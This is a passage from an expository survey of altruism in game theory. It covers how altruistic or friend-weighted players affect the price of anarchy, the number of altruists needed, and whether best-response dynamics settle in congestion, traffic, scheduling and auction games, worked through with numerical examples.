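The range in the last column widens slowly as delays get steeper. With no limit on steepness, it covers every mixture of the two types, so for any mixture there are delays for which the worst harm from altruists exceeds the price of anarchy for selfish traffic. The title of Brown's paper refers to this result, but the two figures come from different networks. On the three roads above, selfish traffic is already optimal, so altruists cannot improve it.

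The example also depends on the altruists being completely altruistic. At α = 0.9, they count the main road as 1.9 hours when it carries half the traffic, so they stay on the main road and the human drivers use the old road. They can still cause harm if the mountain road takes only 1.9 hours, but the total then rises to 1.45 instead of 1.5.

### When altruists cannot do harm

Hill and Brown proved in 2024 that altruism either helps or does no harm on certain series-parallel networks. This is compatible with the earlier result because it adds two conditions: altruists and selfish drivers must have access to the same routes, and every route that the roads physically allow must be open. Hill and Brown call a network that meets the second condition Braess-resistant, after Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's trip longer.

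| | Brown | Hill and Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Routes open to each type | may differ | the same for both |
| Routes through the network | some may be closed | all open |
| Delays | any convex function | polynomials with nonnegative coefficients |
| Mixed traffic compared with | all-selfish traffic | the same traffic with slightly fewer altruists |
| Effect of altruists on total time | can raise it by a factor of up to 1 + p/2 | never raise it |

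The later paper's comparison is more detailed. It shows that each small increase in the altruistic share leaves the total time the same or lower, so a series of such increases starting from all-selfish traffic can't raise the total time either.

Both conditions are necessary. The three-road example above violates the first, and Hill and Brown use the same kind of example. For the second, they send two units of traffic through a network with two stages. Each stage has a road that takes x hours when it carries x units and another that always takes 1 hour. A direct road takes 3 hours, and drivers may not combine the two 1-hour roads. If everyone is selfish, each trip takes 2 hours, for a total of 4. If half the traffic is altruistic, the selfish half can use both congestible roads and still take 2 hours. An altruist then counts any route through the stages as at least 3 hours, so the altruists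 can take the direct road, which raises the total to 5. If drivers could combine the two 1-hour roads, the altruists would, and the total would stay at 4.

Equal access is hard to satisfy in real traffic. Cars that start from different towns have different routes, and lorries or self-driving cars may not be allowed on every road. The theorem is easier to apply to something like a set of servers that any job can use.

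### Populations with two strategies

Altruists can also do harm outside traffic. In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) studied large populations whose members meet in pairs and either cooperate or defect. Each member is either selfish or fully altruistic, and full altruists choose whichever strategy would raise the population's average payoff.

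The result depends on how the average payoff changes with the share u of cooperators. If the curve is concave, so that each further cooperator adds less than the one before, altruists never make the population worse off than if everyone were selfish. Altruists can do harm only if the curve is convex, so that cooperation raises the average payoff mainly once it is widespread, and there are enough of them.

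Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 21 each, two defectors get 20 each, and a lone defector gets 22 while the cooperator gets 1. The average payoff is

20 − 17u + 18u².

Selfish players always defect, so a population of them has an average payoff of 20. The first cooperators mostly meet defectors, so they lower the average, which reaches its minimum of about 16 when 47 per cent cooperate. At that point, a small change in the cooperation rate barely affects the average, so altruists are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If at least 47 per cent of the population is altruistic, this cooperation rate is an equilibrium, with an average payoff 20 per cent lower than among selfish players.

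That equilibrium is a tipping point like the one in Milchtaich's public goods example, and a small disturbance would end it. But altruists can lower the average even without that equilibrium. Suppose 60 per cent of the population is altruistic and all the altruists cooperate. The average is then 16.3. A single altruist who defected would lower it further, so each strictly prefers to cooperate, even though the average would return to 20 if they all defected together. The same is true whenever altruists make up between 47 and 94 per cent of the population. Above 94 per cent, the average is higher when all the altruists cooperate than when everyone defects.

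With different payoffs, the same kind of game has a concave average-payoff curve. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 6. If a fraction u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is 2 + 3u − 2u². It rises with every altruist until 75 per cent of the population cooperates, when it reaches 3.125. Any further altruists defect, because more cooperation would lower the average.

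### How many altruists are needed?

A planner who knows the best arrangement may want to persuade as few players as possible to be altruistic. Hoefer and Skopalik defined two thresholds for atomic games in which every player is either selfish or fully altruistic. The optimal stability threshold is the smallest number of altruists for which some equilibrium is optimal, and the optimal anarchy threshold is the smallest number for which every equilibrium is optimal. In the example with three drivers, both thresholds are 1.

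The anarchy threshold may not exist, because even a population of full altruists can reach an equilibrium that isn't optimal. Suppose machines A and B take 8 minutes per job, so that two jobs on the same machine take 16 minutes each, and machine C takes 4 minutes per job. One job can run on A or B, and the other two can run on B or C. If the first job is on B and the other two share C, each takes 8 minutes, for a total of 24. (Hoefer and Skopalik give this total as 32, apparently in error.) The best arrangement puts one job on each machine, for a total of 20. But no single move lowers the total, since moving the first job to A leaves it at 24 and moving one of the others to B raises it to 36.

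If every job can run on every machine, both thresholds are easy to compute. Hoefer and Skopalik's algorithm tries each possible number of altruists and finds the best and worst equilibria for it. An arrangement is an equilibrium exactly when the longest current delay of any selfish player is no more than the shortest delay available by moving, and the same holds for the altruists' perceived delays. The algorithm can therefore fix these four values and fill the machines one by one, without listing every arrangement.

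When players have access to different machines, it also matters which of them become altruists. Hoefer and Skopalik find the stability threshold for a given optimal set of loads by matching players to places:

1. Give each machine as many places as it has jobs in the optimum.
2. Link each player to every place on the machines it can use.
3. Give a link a cost of 0 if a selfish player would be content with that machine at those loads, and a cost of 1 otherwise.
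4. Find the cheapest way to match every player to a different place.

The total cost is the number of altruists needed, and the players to persuade are those with links of cost 1. A full altruist is content with any place in an optimal arrangement. The three drivers have two places on the main road, each at a cost of 0, and one on the bypass at a cost of 1, so they need one altruist.

The same method works if each player has its own price for accepting each machine, and standard algorithms find the matching quickly. The planner can also use a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a payment rule under which players have no reason to misstate their prices.

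The problem is much harder when players choose routes through a network. Hoefer and Skopalik proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether the planner needs any altruists, even with three players, linear delays and a series-parallel network whose optimal loads are known. Their proof constructs a road network from a known hard problem, that of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums.

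Three drivers cross a network built from the numbers 4, 1 and 1. Each number gives a stage with two parallel roads, one that takes that many minutes per user and one that takes twice as many. The stages are joined end to end, and a direct road that takes 4.5 minutes per user bypasses them all. In the optimum, one driver takes the direct road and the other two go through the stages without sharing a road. Each trip through the stages takes 6 minutes, the sum of the three numbers, plus the numbers of the stages where that driver uses the slower road. The two trips total 18 minutes. A selfish driver whose trip takes more than 9 minutes would switch to the direct road, which takes 9 minutes with two users. Selfish drivers therefore keep to the optimum only if both trips take exactly 9 minutes, which requires splitting the numbers into two groups with equal sums. No such split exists for 4, 1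 and 1. The closest one gives trips of 10 and 8 minutes, so the planner needs an altruist for the 10-minute trip. With 3, 2 and 1, the drivers can split the numbers equally, so the planner needs no altruist.

Telling whether the threshold is 0 or 1 is hard, so no efficient algorithm can estimate it to within any fixed factor unless all problems of this kind have efficient solutions. The problem is easier when traffic is continuous. Kaporis and Spirakis showed how to compute the smallest altruistic share that makes the optimum stable in any network where all drivers have the same origin and destination.

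## What happens when players care only about friends or teammates?

A full altruist gives the same weight to everyone's costs. Most people care more about some others than about strangers, so one altruism level per player isn't enough to describe them. Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues, in *Inefficiency of Games with Social Context*, use a matrix of weights instead, in which αᵢⱼ is the weight that player i gives to player j's cost. Player i's perceived cost is

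αᵢ₁ × player 1's cost + αᵢ₂ × player 2's cost + … + αᵢₙ × player n's cost.

If each player gives itself weight αᵢᵢ = 1 and everyone else weight α, this is the perceived cost from Ledyard's model. The matrix also describes a social network, with an arrow from each player to everyone it cares about, and these friendships need not be mutual.

### Two friends and a stranger

Faye, Gus and Hal each have one job to run. Machine A takes 10 minutes per job, so two jobs on it take 20 minutes each. Machine B takes 12 minutes per job, and Hal's job can run only on B.

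| | Faye | Gus | Hal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faye and Gus on A, Hal on B | 20 | 20 | 12 | 52 |
| Faye on A, Gus and Hal on B | 10 | 24 | 24 | 58 |

Selfish players settle on the first arrangement, which is also the best one. Suppose instead that Faye and Gus give each other's time full weight and Hal's none. Gus moves to B because the move adds 4 minutes to his own time but saves Faye 10. The friends now spend 34 minutes together instead of 40, but Hal's time doubles and the total rises by 6 minutes.

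If Gus cared equally about Faye and Hal, he would stay on A at any altruism level, because moving would hurt Hal more than it would help Faye. Even if he gives Faye full weight, he has no reason to move as long as he gives Hal a weight of at least a half.

### When the ratio has no limit

Caring more about a friend than about oneself can do far more damage. Suppose Lou's job runs on a machine that takes 1 minute, and Kim's runs on one that takes 99. If Kim moved to Lou's machine, each job would take 2 minutes, so Kim would save 97 minutes and Lou would lose 1. But if Kim gives Lou's time 97 times the weight of her own, the two effects cancel and she has no reason to move. The jobs then take 100 minutes in total, when they could take 4. Larger weights allow larger ratios between the two totals. If Kim gave her own time no weight, she might stay however long her job took.

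Anagnostopoulos and colleagues therefore assume that each player gives itself a positive weight and gives nobody else a larger one. Dividing all of a player's weights by the weight it gives itself, αᵢᵢ, doesn't change its choices, so every αᵢᵢ can be set to 1 and every other weight then lies between 0 and 1. Under this restriction, they prove that the price of anarchy in linear congestion games is at most 7 for any network of friendships. For machines with identical linear delays, where each player uses one machine, their bound is about 4.24.

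### From 2.5 to 5.67

Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, found that the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is exactly 17/3, or about 5.67. It is 2.5 for selfish players and 3 for full altruists, so selective friendship can be much worse than either. The 17/3 result holds even if all friendships are mutual, every weight is 0 or 1 and each player uses a single resource. However, the resources must differ, because the bound of 4.24 applies to identical ones.

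Bilò left open whether coarse correlated equilibria could be worse. Rahn and Schäfer (2013), in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*, proved that they are not. Their proof follows the earlier smoothness argument, with the harm to others at full weight and no credit for players who leave a resource. A resource with x users at equilibrium and y in the optimum then contributes at most y(2x + 1), and for all whole numbers

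y(2x + 1) ≤ (17/5)·y² + (2/5)·x².

Dividing 17/5 by 1 − 2/5 gives 17/3. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues got 7 because they bounded the players' own costs and the harm to friends separately.

Full altruists do better because they count the time they save others by leaving a crowded resource. A player who cares only about friends may have none among the people it delays, so it ignores that saving. Rahn and Schäfer built a long chain of such players in groups of three. Apart from the ends of the chain, the three players in each group have costs of 7, 5 and 5 at equilibrium, for a total of 17. In the optimum, each would have a cost of 1. The player with a cost of 7 could reduce it to 4 by switching alone, but this would delay three friends by 1 each, which cancels out the gain. Switching would also save four units of delay for players it doesn't care about, so a full altruist would switch.

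Friendship can also make the best equilibrium worse. Bilò showed that when friendships are mutual, the price of stability for linear congestion games is between 1.707 and 2, compared with about 1.58 for selfish players and 1 for full altruists. Bilò also used a three-player game to show that games with one-sided friendships can have no pure equilibrium.

Equilibrium quality suffers mainly because players choose whom to care about, not because their levels of altruism differ. For a mixture of selfish players and full altruists, Chen and colleagues gave an upper bound of 7, which a formula from Bilò lowers to 4 for pure equilibria.

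### Paying for what one's presence costs

Rahn and Schäfer asked why altruism worsens the guarantee in some games and leaves it unchanged in others. They defined a social contribution game, in which each player's cost is the amount that player's presence adds to the social cost.

In the three-job example, the total without Gus would be 22 minutes, 10 for Faye and 12 for Hal. If Gus runs his job on A, the total is 52, so he pays 30, of which 20 is for his own time and 10 is for the delay to Faye. If he runs it on B, the total is 58, so he pays 36. He therefore chooses A even if he is selfish.

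Altruism towards everyone cannot change this choice. The social cost is always Gus's payment plus 22, and nothing he does affects the 22. At altruism level α, his perceived cost is

(1 − α)·30 + α·52 = 30 + 22α on A, and (1 − α)·36 + α·58 = 36 + 22α on B.

Machine A is better by 6 at every α, including negative values, which describe a player who wants to harm society. The same calculation works for every player, so the equilibria and the price of anarchy do not depend on α. But this result requires players to care about the total. If Gus cared equally about his own payment and Faye's, he would compare 30 + 30 = 60 on A with 36 + 10 = 46 on B and move to B.

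Social contributions are also useful for games in which players bear only their ordinary costs. If no weight exceeds 1, then when a player switches strategy, its new cost plus the weighted harm to its friends is at most its new cost plus the full harm to all other players. In a congestion game, this upper bound equals the player's social contribution. A smoothness bound for the contributions therefore covers every pattern of friendship, and this is where the expression y(2x + 1) comes from. Rahn and Schäfer also showed that the bounds hold when players are unsure how much others care.

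The same idea explains why altruism leaves the price of anarchy at 2 in valid utility games. Replacing each player's payoff with that player's contribution to welfare gives another valid utility game, so the bound of 2 still applies.

### Scheduling and auctions

In some scheduling games, friendship doesn't worsen the guarantee on equilibrium quality. In one such game, each machine runs its jobs one at a time, shortest first, a job's processing time can differ arbitrarily between machines, and the social cost is the sum of the jobs' finishing times. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues proved an upper bound of 23.31 on the price of anarchy for friends. Rahn and Schäfer reduced this bound to 4, which is the exact price of anarchy for selfish players.

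| Upper bound on the price of anarchy | Selfish players | Friends, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues | Friends, Rahn and Schäfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion games | 2.5 | 7 | 5.67 |
| Scheduling, any processing times | 4 | 23.31 | 4 |
| Scheduling, machines of different speeds | 2 | 7.46 | 4 |
| Scheduling, identical machines | 1.5 | 7.46 | 2 |

If some jobs matter more than others, the bound of 4 also requires that each job matter at least as much as those that run before it on the same machine. Suppose instead that machines run urgent jobs first. Ten urgent jobs, each taking 1 minute, are all on one machine, and nine other machines have nine trivial 1-minute jobs each. The owner of the last urgent job could move it and have it finish after 1 minute instead of 10, but this would delay nine trivial jobs by a minute each. If those jobs belong to friends, the owner has no reason to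 move. The urgent jobs' finishing times then add up to 55 minutes, when they would add up to 10 if each ran on its own machine. This ratio grows without limit as the example gets larger.

Results for auctions vary more. In a second-price auction for one item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 euros to Ivy, who gives Jack's payoff as much weight as her own, and 5 euros to Jack, who is selfish. If Jack bids 5 and Ivy bids nothing, he gets the item free. Ivy has no reason to outbid him, because she would gain 5 euros and he would lose 5. The item then goes to someone who values it at 5 euros instead of 10, so the ratio of the best possible value to the equilibrium value is 2. Rahn and Schäfer proved that this ratio can't exceed 2.

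Search engines sell several advertising slots at once in a similar way, with each advertiser paying the next-highest bid per click. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues' bound for n advertisers who may be friends is 2(n + 1), whereas the bound for selfish advertisers is a small constant. Their theorem gives 2n + 1, but the numbers in its proof give 2(n + 1). One advertiser's bid can affect the profits of all the others, so the harm to friends that an advertiser wants to avoid can grow with the number of friends.

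In *On the Windfall and Price of Friendship*, Meier, Oswald and colleagues studied people in a social network who decide whether to protect themselves against a virus. The network was never worse off when people cared about their direct neighbours than when they were selfish. Welfare did not always rise steadily as friendship grew stronger, but it did when each friend counted for less the more friends a person had.

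### Groups that act as one player

Two friends who choose separately can miss an improvement that requires both to move. A colluding group can change all its members' choices together, so it behaves like a single player whose cost is the sum of theirs. Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler introduced this model in 2006, along with a measure called the price of collusion. For traffic on parallel roads, *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (2015) defines the price of collusion as the social cost of the worst equilibrium with groups divided by that of the worst equilibrium without them.

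If Faye and Gus act as one player, they still put one job on each machine, which raises the total from 52 to 58. Hal has to accept this because his job can run only on B. If it could also run on A, he would move it there and the total would return to 52.

Equal access also matters in larger games. With continuous traffic and convex delays on parallel roads that everyone can use, forming groups never makes total travel time higher than it would be if all drivers were selfish. Huang credits this result to Hayrapetyan and colleagues in *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* and notes that later work extended it to series-parallel networks.

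A group helps because it counts the delays its own members cause each other. If it has traffic g on a road with total traffic f, adding another of its cars increases the group's total delay by d(f) + g·d′(f). An altruist with α = g/f, the group's share of the traffic on that road, perceives the same delay. Two equal companies on Pigou's roads therefore behave like drivers with α = 0.5, and the total delay is 7/9 of an hour instead of 1. *Stackelberg Strategies and Collusion in Network Games with Splittable Flow* (Harks, 2010) proved that with m groups on parallel roads, the price of anarchy is at most m, even if the groups differ in size.

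These comparisons start from drivers who each act alone, but mergers between existing groups can have other effects. Suppose three equal companies use Pigou's roads. Each sends three quarters of its cars by the narrow road, and the average trip takes 48.75 minutes. If two of them merge, the merged company sends only half its cars by the narrow road, to reduce the delay to its own fleet. The third company then sends all its cars that way, taking up part of the freed space. The merged company's average trip now takes 50 minutes and its rival's takes 40. The overall average falls to about 46.7 minutes, but the companies that merged are worse off.

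In other networks, the merged companies can lose more than their rivals gain, or gain less than their rivals lose. Huang proved that a merger never raises total delay if everyone has the same origin and destination, delays are linear and the network is well designed, meaning that the optimal traffic on each road never falls as total traffic grows. If delays are nonlinear or the network is not well designed, a merger can raise total delay. With nonlinear delays, this can happen in a network of just three parallel roads.

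When groups have different origins and destinations, collusion can do harm even with linear delays. Harks reports an example by Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses with a ratio of 1.34, slightly above the limit of 4/3 for drivers who act alone. They proved that the ratio can't exceed 1.5. For steeper delays on general networks, Harks found that two groups are enough to make the ratio arbitrarily large.

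All these groups are fixed. If any set of players could form a coalition whenever it benefited them, fewer outcomes would be stable. In set packing games, players choose sets of items, and no two players can have the same item. *The Quality of Equilibria for Set Packing Games* (2017) shows that the price of anarchy in these games falls from 2 to 1 as the largest possible coalition grows from one player to all of them.

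### Agents with different owners

Harks gives the example of navigation companies that compute routes centrally to minimise their own customers' average travel time. Each company's customers form a group in the sense above. Software agents that jointly minimise one owner's costs would also form a group.

When each agent chooses a whole route or machine, the bound for friends also applies to owners who each control a team of agents. If no joint change lowers a team's total cost, no change by a single member does either. Every pure equilibrium between owners is therefore also an equilibrium between friends who give teammates' costs full weight and outsiders' costs none. With linear delays, the total cost at such an equilibrium is at most 17/3 times the optimum, however many owners there are and however the agents are divided among them. The true limit for separate teams may be lower, because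 the friendships in the worst known examples do not divide the players into such teams. It can't be below 2.5, since each owner might have only one agent.

When each owner cares only about their own agents, the outcome can therefore be worse than if every agent were selfish, as it was with Faye and Gus. The theorems rule this out for continuous traffic on parallel roads that everyone can use, but not for owners whose agents have access to different resources.

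## Do best-response dynamics still settle when players are altruistic?

A guarantee about pure equilibria is useful only if the game has a pure equilibrium and the players reach it. In a congestion game with selfish players, Rosenthal's potential ensures both, because every improving move lowers the potential. Altruists also make moves that raise their own cost, and such moves can raise it. Whether the players still settle depends mainly on whether they all have the same α and on how delays grow with the number of users.

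### Equal altruism

Best-response dynamics always settle in a congestion game when all players have the same α, because every improving move lowers (1 − α)Φ + αC, the blend of potential and social cost introduced earlier. When a player switches strategy, Φ changes by the same amount as that player's own cost, so the blend changes by the same amount as the player's perceived cost.

Milchtaich points out that this works in any game with an exact potential (one that changes by exactly as much as the mover's own cost), and that any shared objective can replace the social cost. For example, drivers also settle if they all give the same weight to the longest trip.

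Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* that when players are fully altruistic, the optimum is stable even if groups of any size can switch together, since no joint change can improve on it. Selfish players may have no such outcome, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two defectors would both gain by switching together.

### One altruist among three selfish players

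A group of altruistic and selfish players may never settle, as Hoefer and Skopalik show with two identical machines and four jobs. A job takes 4 minutes alone on a machine, 8 if two jobs share the machine, 9 if three do and 11 if four do. Mia is a full altruist, and Noah, Olga and Pete are selfish. If Mia and Noah start on machine A, and Olga and Pete on machine B, each job takes 8 minutes, for a total of 32.

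1. Mia moves to B. The three jobs there now take 9 minutes each and Noah's takes 4, so the total falls to 31.
2. Olga moves to A, which cuts her own time from 9 minutes to 8. The total returns to 32.
3. Mia, who now shares B with Pete, moves to A. The total falls to 31 again.
4. Olga moves back to B, cutting her time from 9 minutes to 8. Everyone is where they started.

Changing the order of moves would not make the dynamics settle, because the game has no pure equilibrium. If each machine has two jobs, Mia wants to move. If one machine has three jobs, at least one belongs to a selfish player, who wants to leave. If all four jobs are on one machine, everybody wants to leave.

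Four selfish players would settle with two jobs on each machine, and four full altruists would settle with three on one and one on the other. The mixed group doesn't settle because Mia would rather be the third job on a machine than the second, while the selfish players would rather be the second. The first four jobs on a machine add 4, 12, 11 and 17 minutes to the total, in that order, so the third adds less than the second. Mia doesn't need to be a full altruist to have this preference. At level α she perceives the second place as taking 8 + 4α minutes and the third as taking 9 + 2α, so she prefers the third whenever α exceeds 1/2.

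The game does have a mixed equilibrium in which everyone picks a machine at random. Its expected total is 33 minutes, which is worse than what either four selfish players or four altruists would reach.

### Convex delays

If delays are convex, each extra user raises the delay by at least as much as the one before. A third job then adds at least as much to the total as a second, so Mia no longer has a reason to seek out the busier machine.

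Players with different α still perceive different delays on the same machine, so a game with altruists is a congestion game with player-specific delays. Milchtaich proved in 1996 that if each player chooses one resource and perceived delays never fall as the load rises, such a game has a pure equilibrium, and from any starting point, some short sequence of best responses leads to one. Takazawa points out in *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (2024) that every sequence of best responses reaches an equilibrium when all players have the same delays, but some sequences may not when delays are player-specific.

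A single altruist can produce a cycle even with convex delays. Suppose three machines run six jobs, three of which can't move. Quinn and Rosa are selfish, and Sam is a full altruist.

| Machine | 1 job | 2 jobs | 3 jobs | 4 jobs | Jobs that can't move | Who else can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 10 | 25 | – | 1 | Rosa, Sam |
| B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 23 | 2 | Quinn, Sam |
| C | 11 | 24 | – | – | 0 | Quinn, Rosa |

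Quinn starts on B, and Rosa and Sam on A.

1. Quinn moves to C and cuts his time from 12 minutes to 11.
2. Rosa moves to C and cuts hers from 25 to 24.
3. Sam moves to B, which saves 13 minutes in total on A and adds 12 on B.
4. Quinn moves back to B and cuts his time from 24 to 23.
5. Rosa moves back to A and cuts hers from 11 to 10.
6. Sam moves back to A, which saves 56 minutes on B and adds 55 on A.

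Everyone is back at the start, although the game has two equilibria. If Rosa had moved first, she would have gone to C, cut her time from 25 minutes to 11, and nobody would have wanted to move again. At every point in this cycle exactly two players want to move, and one of them would end the cycle by moving. If the next mover is chosen at random, the players therefore have an even chance of settling at each move. Ackermann and Röglin (2008), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics*, note that moving in random order leads to an equilibrium with probability one in every game of this kind, since a short path to one exists from every state.

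*Pure Nash equilibria in player-specific and weighted congestion games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2009) extends the existence result to matroid games, in which players may choose several resources but can swap them one at a time. Specifically, for any two of a player's strategies, the player must be able to replace any resource that is only in the first with some resource that is only in the second and still have a permitted strategy. A player who needs any two of five machines meets this condition. A driver usually doesn't, because replacing one road on a route with a road from another route seldom gives a connected route. Ackermann and Röglin report that no weaker condition on the structure of the strategies guarantees an equilibrium when delays are player-specific.

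### Convex delays in a network

Hoefer and Skopalik found a road network with convex delays in which a mix of selfish and altruistic drivers has no pure equilibrium. Its core involves two roads. Road A takes 2.4x² minutes with x users, and road B takes x². Two selfish drivers always use B. Tess, also selfish, can take A and then B, or an 18.5-minute bypass. Uma, a full altruist, can take B, or A and then a 17-minute stretch.

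| Uma's route | Tess's route | Tess's time | Total time | Who moves, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | bypass | 18.5 | 45.5 | Tess, to cut her time to 18.4 |
| B | A and B | 18.4 | 66.4 | Uma, to cut the total to 63.2 |
| A | A and B | 18.6 | 63.2 | Tess, to cut her time to 18.5 |
| A | bypass | 18.5 | 45.9 | Uma, to cut the total to 45.5 |

Tess and Uma disagree about which road Uma should use. Uma adds 7 minutes to Tess's trip by using B and 7.2 by using A, so Tess slightly prefers to have her on B. But when Tess uses both roads, the amount Uma would add to the total rises by 18 minutes on B and only 14.4 on A, so Uma prefers A. With linear delays, both comparisons would favour the same road.

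### Telling whether a game has an equilibrium

Hoefer and Skopalik's algorithm for finding the best and worst equilibria on machines also detects when there are none. It runs in a reasonable time if every job can run on every machine and the players have only a few different levels of α. Without those conditions the problem becomes much harder. They proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether a mixture of selfish players and full altruists has a pure equilibrium in either of these cases:

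- Each player picks one machine, players have access to different machines, and delays may level off as load grows.
- All players choose routes between the same two points in a network with quadratic delays.

*Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific Network Congestion Games* (Ackermann and Skopalik, 2008) had already shown that the question is hard for networks with arbitrary player-specific delays, even with two players. Hoefer and Skopalik show that the limited differences between players created by altruism are enough to make it hard.

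The proof for machines turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a game. The goal of the puzzle is to find values for variables that satisfy every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the game, each variable has a selfish player who can use a "true" machine, a "false" machine or a spare machine. The "true" and "false" machines take 9 minutes per job, and the spare takes 10 minutes for one job and 17 for two. Each clause also has a selfish player, who can use any machine that would be free if one part of the clause held. For instance, if the clause contains "x is true", its player can use x's "false" machine, which would be free if x were true. Mia, Noah, Olga and Pete play the same game as before, except that Mia can also use the spare machine.

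If the puzzle has a solution, the variable players choose the machines that match it, and the clause players fit on the machines left free. Mia takes the spare machine, where she adds 10 minutes to the total instead of the 11 she would add as the third job on another machine, and nobody wants to move.

If the puzzle has no solution, some clause player has to share a machine with a variable player, whose job then takes at least 18 minutes, so the variable player moves to the spare machine. Mia would then add 24 minutes by using it too, so she goes back to the other three and their game never settles. A fast method for recognising games with an equilibrium would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, and no such method is known.

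### Linear delays

Hoefer and Skopalik proved that when delays are linear, every sequence of improving moves ends in an equilibrium, on any network and with any mixture of altruism levels, but the number of moves can be exponential in the size of the game.

Suppose resource e takes aₑx + bₑ minutes with x users. A player alone on it spends aₑ + bₑ minutes, and each other user adds aₑ. Any two users of a resource therefore delay each other by the same amount. Let hᵢ be the number of minutes player i would spend if nobody else were playing, and let Mᵢ be the total delay that the other players add. Mᵢ is then also the total delay that player i adds to the others.

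An altruist counts Mᵢ once for its own sake and again, with weight αᵢ, for the sake of the others. When player i switches strategy, its perceived cost therefore changes by

Δhᵢ + (1 + αᵢ)·ΔMᵢ,

where Δ stands for the change in a quantity. Dividing by 1 + αᵢ does not affect whether the change is an improvement. Now let M be the sum, over all pairs of players, of the delay that each of the two causes the other. When player i moves, M changes by ΔMᵢ and no other player's h changes. Every improving move therefore lowers the function

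P = M + Σᵢ hᵢ/(1 + αᵢ).

The social cost C is Σᵢ hᵢ + 2M, so doubling P gives the form that Hoefer and Skopalik use:

Ψ = C + Σᵢ ((1 − αᵢ)/(1 + αᵢ))·hᵢ.

If the delays have no fixed part, hᵢ is the sum of aₑ over the resources that player i uses. Ψ is a weighted potential, so it falls whenever a player's move lowers that player's perceived cost, but the size of the fall also depends on which player moves.

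The three drivers from the beginning, one full altruist and two selfish, illustrate this. A driver alone would take 10 minutes on the main road and 32 on the bypass. With all three on the main road, Ψ is 90 + 10 + 10 = 110, because the altruist's h has a coefficient of 0. If the altruist moves to the bypass, Ψ falls to 72 + 10 + 10 = 92, and the drivers have settled. If a selfish driver were on the bypass instead, Ψ would be 72 + 32 + 10 = 114, and that driver would return to the main road.

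Hoefer and Skopalik call the result surprising, because congestion games with arbitrary player-specific linear delays need not have a potential. Games with altruists are a special case of these. Dividing player i's perceived delay by 1 + αᵢ gives a function with slope aₑ for every player, so the scaled delays differ only in their constant terms.

The argument fails for quadratic delays because they are not mutual. If a resource takes x² minutes when it has x users, the third user spends 8 minutes more than it would alone but delays the other two by 5 minutes each, or 10 in total. The fourth user spends 15 minutes more than it would alone and delays the others by 21 in total. The ratio of harm done to harm suffered depends on the number of other users, so an altruist's concern for others no longer multiplies Mᵢ by a constant.

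Mutual effects also explain why some games outside traffic settle. Suppose each person in a social network chooses one strategy and uses it in a symmetric two-player game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with every neighbour. Hoefer and Skopalik show that when each player has two strategies, these games are equivalent to congestion games with linear delays, so best-response dynamics settle for any mixture of altruism levels. By contrast, Chen and colleagues mention a network game in which players weigh the cost of a vaccine against the risk of infection, and which may have no pure equilibrium when players are altruistic.

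### Players of different sizes

Linear delays do not guarantee that best-response dynamics settle if players differ in size. Suppose five convoys share two roads, and each lorry on a road adds a minute to the trip of every convoy there. Vera has 5 lorries and is fully altruistic, so she wants to minimise the sum of the five convoys' travel times. Walt has 10 lorries and is selfish. The other three convoys are single lorries with selfish drivers.

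Walt always avoids Vera, because sharing a road with her takes at least 15 minutes and the other road takes at most 13. The single lorries avoid Walt, because sharing with him takes at least 11 minutes and joining Vera takes at most 8. The only possible equilibrium therefore has Walt alone on one road and everyone else on the other, for a total of 10 + 4 × 8 = 42 minutes. But Vera can reduce the total to 39 by joining Walt, since the two of them then spend 15 minutes each and the three single lorries spend 3 each. Walt then moves to the other road, the single lorries move to Vera's, and Vera wants to join Walt again.

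Even a slightly altruistic player in Vera's place can prevent an equilibrium. At altruism level α, this requires more than 1 + 1.4/α small vehicles of equal size, which together take up as much room as the three single lorries. Hoefer and Skopalik also proved that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete with three identical roads and a single full altruist.

The trouble is that Vera's convoy delays a single lorry by 5 minutes, while that lorry delays her convoy by only 1. If she adds up the delays of lorries instead of convoys, the two effects are equal again, since a minute's delay to each of five lorries counts as much as five minutes' delay to one. Joining Walt would then raise the total from 8² + 10² = 164 to 3² + 15² = 234, so she stays where she is. Hoefer and Skopalik proved that with this weighted social cost, best-response dynamics settle for any mixture of altruism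 levels if delays are linear.

The usual argument that equally altruistic players settle doesn't work with the unweighted total. Selfish convoys have a potential, but how much it changes depends on the size of the convoy that moves, so convoys with the same α do not all minimise the same blend. Whether they still always settle was an open question when Hoefer and Skopalik wrote.

### Scheduling policies

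When jobs have different lengths, the rule each machine uses to schedule its jobs can determine whether altruistic job owners settle. *Stability and Convergence in Selfish Scheduling with Altruistic Agents* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2009) compared several such rules, using the sum of all finishing times as the social cost.

Under Shortest-First, each machine runs its jobs one at a time, from shortest to longest. Suppose two identical machines have four jobs that take 1, 4, 5.9 and 6 minutes. The owner of the shortest job is a full altruist and the others are selfish. The 1- and 4-minute jobs start on machine A, and the 5.9- and 6-minute jobs start on machine B.

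1. Job 6 moves to A, where it finishes after 11 minutes instead of 11.9.
2. Job 4 moves to B, where it runs first and finishes after 4 minutes instead of 5.
3. Job 5.9 moves to A, where it finishes after 6.9 minutes instead of 9.9.
4. Job 1 moves to B. It finishes after 1 minute on either machine, but on A it delays two jobs and on B only one.

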